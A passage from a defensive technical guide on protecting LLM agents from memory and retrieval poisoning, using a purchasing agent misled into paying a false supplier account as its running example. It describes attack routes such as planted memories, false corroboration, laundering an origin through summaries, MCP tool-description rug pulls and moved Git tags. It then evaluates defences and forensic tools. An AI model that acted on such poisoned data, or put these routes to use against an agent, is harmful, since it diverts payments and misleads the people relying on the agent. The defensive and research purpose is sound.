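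With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones, which kept out false memories but left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each a perfect score, although 54 of the 82 were poisoned. A later check when memories are read would have kept all 54, because they started with the highest possible score.

All 54 contained the marker "Knowledge:", which was on the defence's list of suspicious phrases, so this implementation may explain part of the failure. But the scores depended heavily on the model's confidence, which a well-worded false claim can raise. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking such claims against a database that the agent can't change. For the purchasing agent, that database is the separate list of confirmed account numbers.

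### A working implementation

OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard* is free software that applies several of these controls by screening every read and write between an agent and its memory. It compares hashes to detect changes to entries that should stay fixed. It also looks for passwords, personal data, planted instructions, attempts to modify protected entries, unusual sizes and unusually rapid changes. A policy file determines whether the software allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks each suspicious item. The software also saves snapshots of the memory.

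According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the detectors caught 37 of 40 attacks in the project's own benchmark and flagged none of the 15 harmless entries. A typical check took 59 microseconds. The benchmark is small, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. Two of the missed attacks were access tokens slightly longer than the pattern allowed for, and the third was an oversized entry just below the size limit. Attackers can also disguise text by encoding it or substituting lookalike letters. The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, calls the present detectors "a first layer".

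None of the detectors would recognise "Harland Packaging: account ending 7713" as false. The protected entries are more useful here because they restrict where the agent can write, whatever the wording. If the company keeps supplier accounts under a protected name, the software can block the agent from changing them. The company would still need to stop the agent from taking an account number from an ordinary note.

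### Trust labels and the lowest-trust rule

A trust label is a mark on a piece of data that records how far its source is trusted, and software uses it to limit what the data may influence. The software stores the label separately from the text, where the agent can't edit it. A derived entry is a summary, memory or document that the agent made from other data. Its label follows from those of its inputs:

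L(y) = min(L(x₁), …, L(xₙ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, y is the derived entry, and L is the level of trust. A summary of nine signed policies and one stranger's web page gets the web page's level of trust. Rewriting the summary, or saving it and reading it back a month later, doesn't raise that level.

The second rule is that an agent may use low-trust data in an answer, but not as authorisation for a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings. Ordinary code enforces this just before the tool runs, so the result doesn't depend on how the model responds to the label. In the experiments by Zang and colleagues, attacks succeeded more than half the time even when memories from tools were labelled as untrusted, because the agent could still act on what it read.

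Software can't observe which parts of a prompt the model used when it wrote a sentence, so it has to count everything in the prompt as an input. The purchasing agent reads emails from strangers in every session, so within a month almost every note it wrote would have the lowest label. The company can avoid some of this by having ordinary code write routine records. For instance, the payment tool can record each payment from its own confirmation, without passing the text through the model.

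### A supplier's changed bank details

Suppose Harland really does change banks and emails its customers the new account number, ending in 7713. With trust labels, the change would go through these steps:

1. The email arrives through an inbox that anyone can write to, so the software labels it untrusted.
2. The agent notes that Harland has a new account. The note inherits the email's label.
3. A clerk asks whether Harland has changed banks. The agent may use the note to answer that an email gives a new account and that nobody has confirmed it.
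4. On Monday, the planner proposes a payment to the account ending in 7713. The payment tool checks the label on the account number and holds the payment.
5. A clerk confirms the change with Harland by phone, and the company's bank confirms that the account is in Harland's name. The signing service then approves a new directory record with a trusted label, and the payment goes ahead using that record.

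The email and the note keep their untrusted label. The company has added a trusted record with its own evidence, which is safer than relabeling a stranger's text as trusted.

The payment tool has to check the labels on individual values. The invoice is also untrusted, so a rule that blocked payments whenever untrusted text was present would block every payment. Here the account number comes from a trusted record, and ordinary code compares the invoice's amount with the purchase order.

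Labels would not have prevented the £14,200 loss in the original case, because the false number would have had the directory's trusted label and the agent's note would have inherited it. Labels carry forward the company's trust in a source even when that trust is misplaced.

### Three ways to lose an origin

Labels also fail if the software loses track of where data came from. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways this can happen:

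- **Summarising.** The agent rewrites a web page in its own words, and the software treats the result as the agent's own note.
- **Repetition by a trusted tool.** An attacker's text goes into a tool the company trusts, and the software labels the tool's output as trusted.
- **False corroboration.** The attacker plants the same claim in several places, and the software counts the copies as agreement.

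Louck's system, TMA-NM, labels each memory based on the channel it came through, such as the user's own messages, an authenticated tool or the open web. Summaries inherit the lowest label of their sources. A tool's output inherits the lowest label among its inputs, which closes the second route without the software having to inspect the tool's inner workings.

TMA-NM lets an untrusted value lead to a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves the action. Each approval covers one tool, value and amount, and works once, so nobody can reuse it or swap the account number afterwards. TMA-NM also logs its decisions in a way that reveals any later changes to the record.

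Louck tested this rule with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. The system had three memory slots, allowed at most two sessions and required two confirmations. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted item caused a consequential action without those confirmations or the user's approval. Louck also used the checker to show that the same system is open to attack if its rules rely on a memory's content or on derivation links that a paraphrase can break. An induction argument extends the guarantee to larger systems, but Louck did part of it by hand.

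The experiments used eight models from six developers. These are the averages, with the second column covering all three ways of losing an origin:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attacks that hid their origin and succeeded | Legitimate but unconfirmed actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring each memory's content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Recording what each memory came from | 0% | 47% | 0% |
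| Labels that last only one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every defence allowed all the confirmed legitimate actions, so TMA-NM didn't reach zero successful attacks by blocking everything. When Louck removed the route through two confirmations in a related test, attacks still failed, but the agent completed only 77% of its tasks instead of 96%. TMA-NM also stopped every attack in a test with Mem0, a widely used memory system that rewrites what it stores. Without a defence, half of those attacks had succeeded.

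The comparison is less informative than the table suggests. Louck wrote the rival defences as stand-ins for published systems. The one with single-session labels treats everything in memory as clean, so it could not do better than an undefended agent. TMA-NM's score also follows largely from its design. If the labels are correct and code refuses untrusted values, fooling the model doesn't help the attacker. The experiment shows that the software applies its rule correctly, but it doesn't measure how often a real company would label its data correctly.

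The guarantee therefore depends on each channel being authenticated and the confirming sources being independent. One compromised source couldn't get a false value through, but two independent compromised sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three confirmations stopped them. The software must also identify which remembered value the agent used in a tool call. Some of Louck's tests did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. TMA-NM protects only consequential actions, so the agent can still give false answers. Nobody has measured how often two independent sources exist for routine business decisions.

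### Hiding low-trust content from the agent

A simpler use of labels is to remove low-trust content before the agent reads it. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes such a filter for agents that work on software projects. It ranks content by its author and by whether one of the project's maintainers has endorsed it:

| Level | Typical content |
|---|---|
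| Merged | Code that maintainers have accepted into the main version |
| Approved | Comments and proposals from owners, members and collaborators |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from users with no history on the project |
| Blocked | Anything from a user the project has banned |

The maintainer sets a minimum level for each agent. An agent that rewrites code might see only merged content, while one that sorts bug reports has to read what the public sends. A maintainer can raise an item to the approved level with a label or a thumbs-up, and a thumbs-down overrides the thumbs-up. The software logs everything it removes, so the maintainer can adjust a setting that hides too much.

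This works well where people already review contributions, because the labels come from decisions they would make anyway. GitHub acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can post content that the filter will approve. The filter also treats everything in a private project as approved, so an outsider's text that an employee pastes into a private discussion would reach the agent. The purchasing agent couldn't rely on a filter like this for its inbox, since it has to read invoices from outsiders.

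### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent use outside data without that data determining the agent's steps. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how CaMeL works. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted documents but has no tools. Separate software runs the program and calls the tools.

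For the purchasing agent, the program might go through the inbox, have the quarantined model extract the supplier, order number and amount from each invoice, compare them with the purchase order and pay the account in the directory. An instruction hidden in an invoice can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program never reads the invoice. The instruction can change only the values that the quarantined model extracts, so CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks those records against a policy before each tool call.

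*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that adds labels to the usual agent loop. FIDES hides an untrusted tool result in a variable, so the planner sees only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the planner needs information from the variable, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer. This limits what an attacker can send. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an account number, for example, although the attacker may still be able to choose the answer.

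Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. When a tool call breaks a policy, FIDES blocks it before the tool runs and can ask a person to decide. Developers have to label each data source because FIDES treats unlabelled sources as trusted, so forgetting to label the email tool would remove the protection. If the planner reads untrusted text directly, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

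### The cost in completed tasks

FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when the researchers enforced suitable policies. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of them and performed tasks about as well as an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's drawbacks as comparatively modest and expects them to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

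Costa and colleagues found that, with the policy checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic planner because it works in a more complicated way. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when using GPT-4o and 16% more when using OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. The gain comes from hiding untrusted text, which leaves the planner free to use tools that the policies would otherwise block. The gain doesn't mean that adding security made an ordinary agent more useful.

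The loss of performance can be much larger. In the experiments on data injection described earlier, strict tracking of every value more than halved the number of tasks the agent completed. A builder should measure how much tracking reduces performance on the agent's own tasks, under the policies it will run with.

### Tasks that require acting on outside content

The main objection to these designs is that many useful tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data contained. Forwarding the latest invoice to the finance director without reading it comes close. Their example of the opposite is a request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. The agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list, and anyone who can add to the list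 can influence what the agent does.

Paying invoices falls between these. The inbox determines which payments the agent makes, but each payment follows the same steps, so a program written in advance can handle any number of them. Outside data can determine which existing purchase orders are used, but it can't create one or supply an account number. The company gives up little by using such a design here.

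A general office assistant would lose more. A supplier might write, "Please order 40 more pallets and cancel Thursday's collection." No fixed program anticipates every request like this, and the assistant couldn't do the task if a narrow format left out the request. The company could let the assistant draft both actions and have an employee approve them, or let it act alone only where someone can easily reverse the result. The company should reserve approvals for actions that spend money, send data outside or change who has access, so that there are few enough for people to still read them.

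## Keeping versions and reviewing changes

People can review the agent's data as well as its actions, so that one decision about Harland's account number covers every later payment to Harland. To do this, the company needs a system that records each change to the data and holds it back until somebody approves it. Programmers have long used such systems, which they call version control.

### How version control works

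A repository is a collection of files and their history. When someone saves a change, the system makes a commit, an unchangeable copy of all the files at that moment, with the author's name, the time and usually a short explanation. In Git, the most widely used system, a commit's name is a hash of its contents and the previous commit's name, so altering an old commit changes the name of every later one.

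Software can compare any two commits and show only what differs between them. This comparison is called a diff. For the altered supplier directory, it would look like this:

```
- Harland Packaging | account ending 9026
+ Harland Packaging | account ending 4471
```

The other 399 suppliers don't appear, so a reviewer doesn't have to know where to look.

People usually propose changes on a branch, a separate line of commits. The main version stays the same until someone merges the branch into it. A release is a version the company has approved for use.

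A nightly backup would have preserved the account ending in 9026 too, but version control also records who changed the number and why, and lets someone review a change before the agent reads it. The company still needs backups, because someone who destroys the only copy of a repository destroys its history as well.

### What belongs in one release

Keeping old versions of the documents isn't enough to reconstruct what the planner read, because search results depend on several other things that can change.

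| Component | What can go wrong if it changes unrecorded |
|---|---|
| Documents and records | The agent uses a different account number or payment limit |
| Division into passages | A rule and its exception land in separate passages, and the search returns only one |
| Embedding model | The same query finds different pages |
| Index | A search misses a page that is still in the wiki |
| Instruction files | The agent follows different standing rules |
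| Tool descriptions | The planner uses the payment tool differently |
| Scanner rules | The scanner removes a sentence it used to let through, or the reverse |
| Memory | The agent recalls a note it didn't have last week |

Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, measured how much search results change when the embedding model changes or documents are added. They ran 100 queries on 5,000 documents with three embedding models and compared the top 50 results. Any two models had only 43% to 54% of these results in common. In another test, they added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920, and roughly 20% of the original top 50 dropped out. The remaining documents kept their order. A harmless upload can therefore push a policy page out of the results even if nobody edits the page.

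Repeated searches of an unchanged index can give identical results, so an unexplained difference is worth investigating. *Local Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Document QA* (2025) advises anyone reproducing its results to check for changes in the passages or the embedding model if the share of relevant documents found in the top ten results shifts by more than 1.5 percentage points. A company would have to set its own threshold.

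The company can list the components in a manifest, a short file that gives the version and hash of each one. The manifest's own hash then identifies the whole release. The manifest should use SHA-256, since many Git repositories still name their commits with the weaker SHA-1.

A manifest makes the planner's inputs reproducible, but the same inputs may still produce a different plan, because models usually generate text with some randomness and providers replace old models. The company should therefore also record the model version and save the full prompt.

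### Tools for different kinds of data

Git works well for instruction files, wiki pages, tool descriptions and scanner rules because it shows readable diffs of text. It is a poor fit for large files such as scanned contracts or a search index. DVC keeps such files in ordinary storage and puts a small pointer to each one in Git. lakeFS offers branches and commits for an entire storage system, which suits a company with millions of files. In November 2025, lakeFS (2025) announced that it had acquired the DVC project, which remains open source.

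Apache Iceberg is a format for large database tables. According to Apache Iceberg's *Branching and Tagging*, each table has a log of its snapshots, and its owner can name a snapshot and decide how long to keep it. Katz (2026), the chief technology officer of lakeFS, reports that lakeFS can now manage Iceberg tables as well as files. A directory of 400 suppliers needs neither Iceberg nor lakeFS and could be kept as a text file in Git.

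Versioned memory for agents is more recent. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* and Letta's *MemFS* describe commercial systems that save old versions automatically. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that does the same for Google's open-source agent toolkit.

| Memory system | What one version covers | How long versions last | How to go back |
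|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (beta) | One memory, a text document | 30 days, longer for recent versions | Write the old text back |
| Google Cloud | One memory | 365 days by default, but at most 48 hours after the memory's deletion | One command |
| Letta | All memory files, in Git | As long as the repository keeps them | Git commands |
| ChronoMem | The whole memory | Until a rollback removes the later ones | A version number or a request in words |

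Anthropic also records which user, key or session made each change. When Google Cloud merges new information into an existing memory, it keeps the text it originally extracted from the source, and developers can label each revision with its source. Both features preserve some information about a memory's origin that summarising would erase.

A version of a single memory doesn't show what else the agent remembered at the time, so a company using Anthropic's or Google's system has to log the version of every memory a session reads. ChronoMem avoids this by saving the agent's entire memory at each write. Logging the exact version number is still much more reliable than describing an earlier state in words. When users gave such descriptions, ChronoMem selected the right version first time in only 20.5% of cases on one benchmark and fewer than 40% on another.

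Su and colleagues also tested whether a model could ignore everything after a certain point when told to. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.3 out of 100 on questions about an earlier state when it had only that instruction, and 36.1 when the software selected and restored an old version of the memory. Telling the purchasing agent to ignore last week's notes is therefore less reliable than restoring a version without them.

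### From a proposed change to a payment

For the purchasing agent, a change would go through six steps:

1. A clerk proposes the change on a separate branch, which the agent can't read.
2. Software scans the new text, checks its format and confirms that any new account number comes with a record of the phone call to the supplier.
3. A second person reads the diff and approves or rejects it.
4. Software merges the approved change, rebuilds the affected part of the index and runs a few standard searches. It then writes the manifest, and the signing service signs it.
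5. An administrator pins the agent to the new release, meaning that its settings name that release by its hash. The agent's software loads nothing else from the versioned sources, and it changes releases only between sessions.
6. The software records the release with every plan.

Iceberg tables can follow the same order. A guide hosted by Mintlify gives the commands for writing new rows to an audit branch, testing them there, and updating the main table only if they pass.

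Step 3 follows SLSA's *Source*, a set of requirements for trustworthy software development. At its highest level, two trusted people must approve every change to a protected branch. Their approval covers only the final version, so a change edited during the review must be reviewed again. Otherwise someone could get a harmless change approved and then add the account ending in 4471.

Step 4 can be slow for a large store. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) points out that frequent updates require recomputing embeddings and rebuilding the index, which takes more computation as the collection grows. The company could group routine wiki edits into one daily release and publish urgent directory changes separately.

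With this procedure, the intruder's edit to Harland's record would not have affected Monday's payment. The agent would have kept reading the approved release, and the edit would still have been a diff pending review, with no phone call to confirm it.

The log for a later payment to Harland might look like this:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Request | "Pay the invoices that are due", finance department, Monday 09:02 |
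| Agent | Software version 5.1, with the exact model version |
| Planning data | Release 118, hash beginning 5f3a9c |
| Directory record | Harland Packaging, version 7, account ending 9026 |
| Policy page | Payment limits, version 12 |
| Memory | Approved notes, snapshot 241 |
| Live data | Invoice email, hash beginning b07e41; purchase order as read at 09:04 |
| Checks | Account on the confirmed list; amount matches the order; below £20,000 |
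| Action | Paid £6,480; bank confirmation 88213 |

Ordinary code writes this log, because the agent could omit a source or record it incorrectly. The invoice arrived after the release, so the company saves a copy with its hash. If Harland later disputes the payment, an investigator can open version 7 of the record and see who approved it.

### Approving a version, not a source

*Your Agent Trusts That Wiki. Should It?* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a team building an agent to repair computer systems at night by following instructions in the company wiki. The agent had permission to delete and recreate whole groups of servers, and a security reviewer asked what would happen if someone edited the wiki page. The builders had agreed to trust the wiki, but they hadn't necessarily agreed to trust every future version of it.

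Srivastava compared two defences in 100 scenarios, 40 of which contained a harmful change to the instructions. A content filter caught 14 of the 40, and checks on the integrity of the source caught 37. The integrity checks also blocked 4 of the 60 legitimate runs, while the filter blocked 2. The three changes that the integrity checks missed altered thresholds and conditions but introduced no new kind of action. A plain hash comparison would have flagged those too, so the tested checks must have been less strict. The test is small and the article gives few details, but the filter's lower detection rate is unsurprising because a harmful instruction can look just like a normal one.

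Tool descriptions have the same weakness. In the WhatsApp demonstration described earlier, the user approved a harmless description, and the server later replaced it. Security companies call this a rug pull. An article on DEV Community points out that MCP allows such changes and doesn't require the user to approve the new description.

PolicyLayer (2026), a security vendor, had found no confirmed case with named victims by April 2026, but the vulnerability is real. Waxell's *MCP Rug Pull Attack* (2026) cites a July 2026 study in which the agent's software did not ask for approval again under any of the eight attack techniques. Waxell sells a product that blocks such changes.

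The approval must cover the content, not just a name. Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?* describes a flaw in the code editor Cursor, which asked users to approve an entry in a settings file once and then ran whatever command that entry later contained. *mcpseal*, a free tool on PyPI, records a hash of each approved tool's name, description and input format in a file that the team keeps in Git, and blocks the tool if its description or input format changes.

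Most of the changes a hash check blocks will be harmless. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* warns that a routine update can reword several descriptions at once, and that a hash can't distinguish such an update from an attack. It recommends sending changes that come with a new software version to a queue for approval instead of raising a security alarm. The old description should stay in use until someone has read the new one.

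The program behind a tool can change even when the tool's description is pinned. For example, a payment tool on someone else's server could start sending money elsewhere while its description stays the same. Where possible, the company should run its own copy of the tool at a fixed version.

### Why a tag is weaker than a hash

Long hashes are hard to read, so developers often give a commit a tag, a name such as "v45". But in Git, anyone with enough access can move a tag to a different commit.

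An attacker exploited this in March 2025 to attack tj-actions/changed-files, a small program that more than 23,000 software projects ran automatically to list which files had changed. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker stole a key that allowed changes to the program's repository and added a malicious commit under the name of Renovate, a trusted bot that updates software components. The commit went into a genuine proposal from the bot, and the repository merged the proposal automatically. The attacker then moved the existing tags to the malicious commit.

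According to a message on an Openwall mailing list (2025), there were 361 tags. A project that had asked for "v45" for months now ran the attacker's code, although nothing in its own files had changed. The code printed passwords and access keys in the project's logs, which were sometimes public. In an alert, CISA (2025) told affected organisations to replace every exposed key.

Projects that named an earlier commit by its hash kept running the old code. The damage was also smaller than the figure of 23,000 users might suggest. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Critical GitHub Attack* (2025) quotes an estimate that only 218 repositories exposed secrets.

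A hash fixes the content but doesn't show that it is safe. Cycode's *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files Supply Chain Attack* lists projects pinned to the malicious commit's hash among those affected. GitHub also makes commits from copies of a repository available at the original's address, even if the original's maintainers never accepted them. Someone choosing a hash should therefore check that the commit is part of the project's main history.

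Pinned software may also fetch other components by tag. The attacker obtained the tj-actions key through a component called reviewdog/action-setup, whose tag had also been moved to malicious code. An instruction file can create the same problem if it tells the agent to follow the latest version of a web page instead of an approved copy.

### Reviews that miss the change

Review didn't stop the tj-actions attack because no person had to approve the bot's proposal. Human reviewers who see dozens of changes a day can be almost as permissive. Small proposals help, and so does software that puts sensitive fields at the top. A clerk who reformats the whole directory and changes one account number should submit the two changes separately, because the new number is easy to overlook among the formatting changes.

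For a large update, the reviewer needs a summary, such as "312 addresses changed, 1 account number changed", and should check the account number individually. A person can't judge a new embedding by reading its numbers, but can approve the source text and let trusted software compute the embedding from it. For a PDF, the reviewer should see both the page and the text that the agent will receive.

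The agent can't wait for a release to learn that a courier is running late. Live data like this should bypass the release, but the system should save a copy, record its hash in the log, and apply the limits on its influence described earlier. Invoices also arrive live, which is why the agent takes the account number from the release rather than from the invoice.

Anthropic's memory stores allow the agent to write by default, and Anthropic warns that later sessions would trust anything an attacker got into a store. The company running the agent can keep new notes in one store and give payment sessions read-only access to another that contains only approved notes.

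### Keeping the history intact

An attacker with enough access may try to rewrite the history to hide a change. Git allows this unless the server blocks it, so SLSA requires the server to accept only commits that build on existing ones and to stop anyone from moving or deleting tags. The server should also record every change to a branch or tag. Unit 42 found that GitHub's audit log left out tag changes for organisations on its free plan. A company can protect itself by copying each release's hash to a log on a separate system that the repository's administrators can't edit.

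Ordinary features can delete version history too. Rolling back to an earlier version in ChronoMem deletes all later ones, which would destroy evidence of an attack. Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, and a planted note can stay harmless for longer than that. The company running the agents should export the history before rolling back and before the 30 days are up.

Storage is usually a smaller problem. An index of a million passages, with 1,024 four-byte numbers for each, takes about 4.1 gigabytes. A full weekly copy would add 213 gigabytes a year, though most versioning tools save space by storing unchanged files only once. Costs can still grow if old versions are never deleted. Tabular's *Creating Branches and Tags* explains that Iceberg by default keeps named snapshots, and all the data they need, indefinitely, and advises setting an expiry date. But a company should keep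 any release that a payment log still refers to.

A permanent history can conflict with privacy law. If a supplier's former contact asks for their phone number to be deleted, the company may have to remove it from old versions as well as the current one. In Git, this changes the hash of every later commit, so the hashes recorded in older logs and pins no longer match. SLSA allows such removals only for legal or privacy reasons and recommends that an administrator and a second trusted person carry them out together. Copies of the number may remain in backups and on employees' computers.

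Anthropic's system can blank the text of an old memory version while keeping the record of who changed it and when. The company can avoid much of the difficulty by storing personal details in a separate database and putting only a reference number in the release. It can then delete the details without altering any hash, but afterwards it can no longer reproduce exactly what the agent read.

### Changes that can skip human review

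Human review adds little when software can fully verify a change. Rebuilding an index from the same approved text doesn't need approval if the result passes its checks, and neither does reformatting a file if a program confirms that every field has kept its value. Payment records that ordinary code writes from the bank's confirmation don't need approval either. Edits to the office calendar can also skip review because the worst they can cause is a late payment.

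Changes that only restrict the agent can take effect at once, with a review afterwards. A clerk who suspects fraud should be able to suspend payments to Harland without waiting for a colleague. An attacker could misuse this to delay a payment, but the company can easily reverse the suspension.

A person should always review changes to account numbers, spending limits, exemptions, instruction files and tool descriptions, and any change that makes a scanner less strict. The list of changes that can skip review needs the same protection, because an attacker who could edit it could avoid review entirely.

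SLSA lets organisations exempt a "trusted robot" from review if no one person can influence its identity or code alone. A program that copies approved files could meet this condition. The purchasing agent shouldn't be exempt even if its code is well protected, because any stranger who emails an invoice can influence what it writes.

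## Tracing poisoned data and restoring a clean state

Suppose the company keeps the logs and versions described above but still lets its agent read the live supplier directory. On day 12, an intruder changes Harland's account number to the one ending in 4471. The agent pays the £14,200 and saves a note with the false number. On day 30, Harland phones to ask why it hasn't been paid.

### The order of work

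The company then takes seven steps:

1. **Stop consequential actions.** An administrator disables the payment tool itself, because the agent might not follow an instruction to stop paying. The agent also stops writing to memory. Someone calls the bank at once, and clerks pay urgent invoices by hand to accounts they have confirmed.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends quarantining suspect data and recording what derives from it before deleting anything, since a repair can erase what investigators need. The company copies the memory, search index, logs and saved prompts to a system that the agent can't reach.
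3. **Find the data behind the harmful plan.** The payment log lists the directory record, policy page, emails and memory snapshot that the agent used.
4. **Find how and when it entered.** The provenance log should show the edit. Without one, an investigator can look for the false number in the middle snapshot, then in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Five checks are enough for 30 daily snapshots, provided the number stayed in the store once it arrived.
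5. **Remove it and everything derived from it**, after closing the route by which it came in.
6. **Test the repaired store** on an isolated copy of the agent, with a payment tool that sends no money.
7. **Resume in stages.** At first, a clerk approves every payment.

Snapshots also help with step 5. Yang and colleagues compare the memory before and after the session that introduced the poison, which separates the original poisoned entries from later ones that copied them.

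### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

The log for the Harland payment points to a single directory record. Step 3 is harder when the agent has answered a question by searching millions of documents. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, the first system for tracing wrong answers to poisoned documents. It needs a user to report the question and the wrong answer.

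RAGForensics repeats the search and takes the top five documents. A language model judges whether each one is meant to induce the wrong answer, without assessing whether that answer is true. RAGForensics sets aside the flagged documents and searches again, so lower-ranked documents move up. It stops when it has found five that pass.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three question-answering datasets and three kinds of attack, planting five texts per question. They collected 50 wrong answers for each combination of dataset and attack. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones it examined. When attackers disguised their texts by including the correct answer, it missed at most 4.7%.

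It did much worse in a later study by some of the same researchers, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On two datasets it missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts, because instructions inside them misled the model judging them.

Their own system, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's verdict. It first decides how far down the search results to look. It takes the documents in groups of five, has the model answer from each group separately, and stops when only half of the groups tried have reproduced the wrong answer. If the first two groups reproduce it and the next two don't, RAGOrigin examines those 20 documents. Each gets a score:

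S = (E + Q + A) / 3

E measures how close the document's embedding is to the question's. Q measures how well a small language model can predict the question's words after reading the document, and A measures how well it can predict the wrong answer's words. The software converts all three to a common scale before averaging them. It then divides the documents into two clusters by score and treats the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

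The full evaluation covered seven datasets and 15 attacks. In the main tests, which used 100 wrong answers for each attack and dataset, RAGOrigin missed at most about 1% of planted texts and wrongly flagged up to 3% of genuine ones. It usually examines a few dozen documents, so 3% is roughly one false alarm per incident. It remained accurate in a store of 16.7 million texts.

Dividing documents into two clusters always produces a "poisoned" one, even if nobody has attacked the store. The researchers therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the model, not the documents, probably caused the error. This check identified 97% of the wrong answers that poisoning had not caused.

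Both systems look for documents that support a wrong answer, so they can flag honest mistakes as well as attacks. Attackers can also report a correct answer as wrong to try to get the company to delete genuine documents. A person should read the flagged documents before anyone removes them. The tests used single questions, whereas an agent may make a payment based on something it read thirty steps earlier.

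### Tracing a harmful action to a memory

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces harmful actions to an agent's memories. The software replays the event once for each memory the agent retrieved, leaving that memory out, and measures how much the harm decreases. It also scores memories by how much they contradict similar ones, then combines the two scores and removes the most suspicious memories.

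In tests with GPT-4o, MemAudit cut the success rate of MINJA, an attack that needs only ordinary queries, from 70% to zero on a question-answering agent and from 83.3% to zero on a shopping agent. Deleting the same number of memories at random did not help.

The zero attack success rates depended on how much weight each score received. On the question-answering agent, the attack success rate after cleaning was zero when the replay score had a weight of 0.6, but 34% at 0.4 and 29% at 0.8. A company investigating a new attack wouldn't know the best weight in advance.

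MemAudit also worked poorly when about a quarter of the memory was poisoned, with attacks on the two agents still succeeding 60% and 86.7% of the time after cleaning. If two notes both give the account ending in 4471, leaving out only one of them changes nothing, so each looks harmless. The purchasing agent could have this problem even if very little of its memory is poisoned, because most of its recent notes about Harland may repeat the false number.

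Replaying an event also requires a log of what the agent retrieved, or a way to reconstruct it. A single incident needs a modest number of replays. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that leaving out one memory at a time takes one replay for each memory retrieved.

### Full or selective restoration

The agent writes 200 memory entries a day. The false note arrived on day 12, so the last clean snapshot is from the end of day 11. Restoring it discards everything from day 12 to day 30, which is 19 days of work:

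19 × 200 = 3,800 entries

With provenance records, the company can instead start from the false note and follow the links to every entry derived from it. If there are 60, it removes 61 entries, including the note, and keeps the other 3,739.

The search fails if a link is missing. Suppose one of the 60 is a summary from day 15, and 24 of the others derive only from that summary. If the software didn't record that the agent had read the false note when it wrote the summary, the search never reaches those 25 entries, removes 36 and reports that it has finished.

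| Method | Entries removed | Unaffected entries lost | Poisoned entries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the day 11 snapshot | 3,800 | 3,739 | 0 |
| Remove the note and all derived entries | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with one link missing | 36 | 0 | 25 |

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in their memory system in *MemTX*. They checked its repair procedure in more than 5 million possible states and found no errors, but the procedure can't repair a derivation that nobody recorded. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a record that would help, in which each entry includes a signed list of the entries it came from.

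Full restoration can also fail if investigators date the poisoning too late. If the poison actually entered on day 9, restoring the day 11 snapshot brings it back.

When the records are doubtful, the company can restore the data from day 11 and add back later entries only if their origin is fully known. It can immediately restore payment records that ordinary code wrote from the bank's confirmations, though those for payments to the false account need a warning attached. A gap in the records then makes the company lose a useful note rather than keep a false one.

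In practice, a trace through complete records might return several hundred entries, most of them harmless, because everything in the prompt counts as an input, as it does with trust labels. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested a narrower set of links drawn by a language model. Repairs based on these links left 44% to 45% of the derived entries alone but still fixed 97% to 100% of the wrong ones. That study concerned facts that had changed, whereas an attacker may write text that hides its influence, so after an attack it is safer to quarantine every derived entry first and release the harmless ones later.

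### How well repairs work in tests

*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded.

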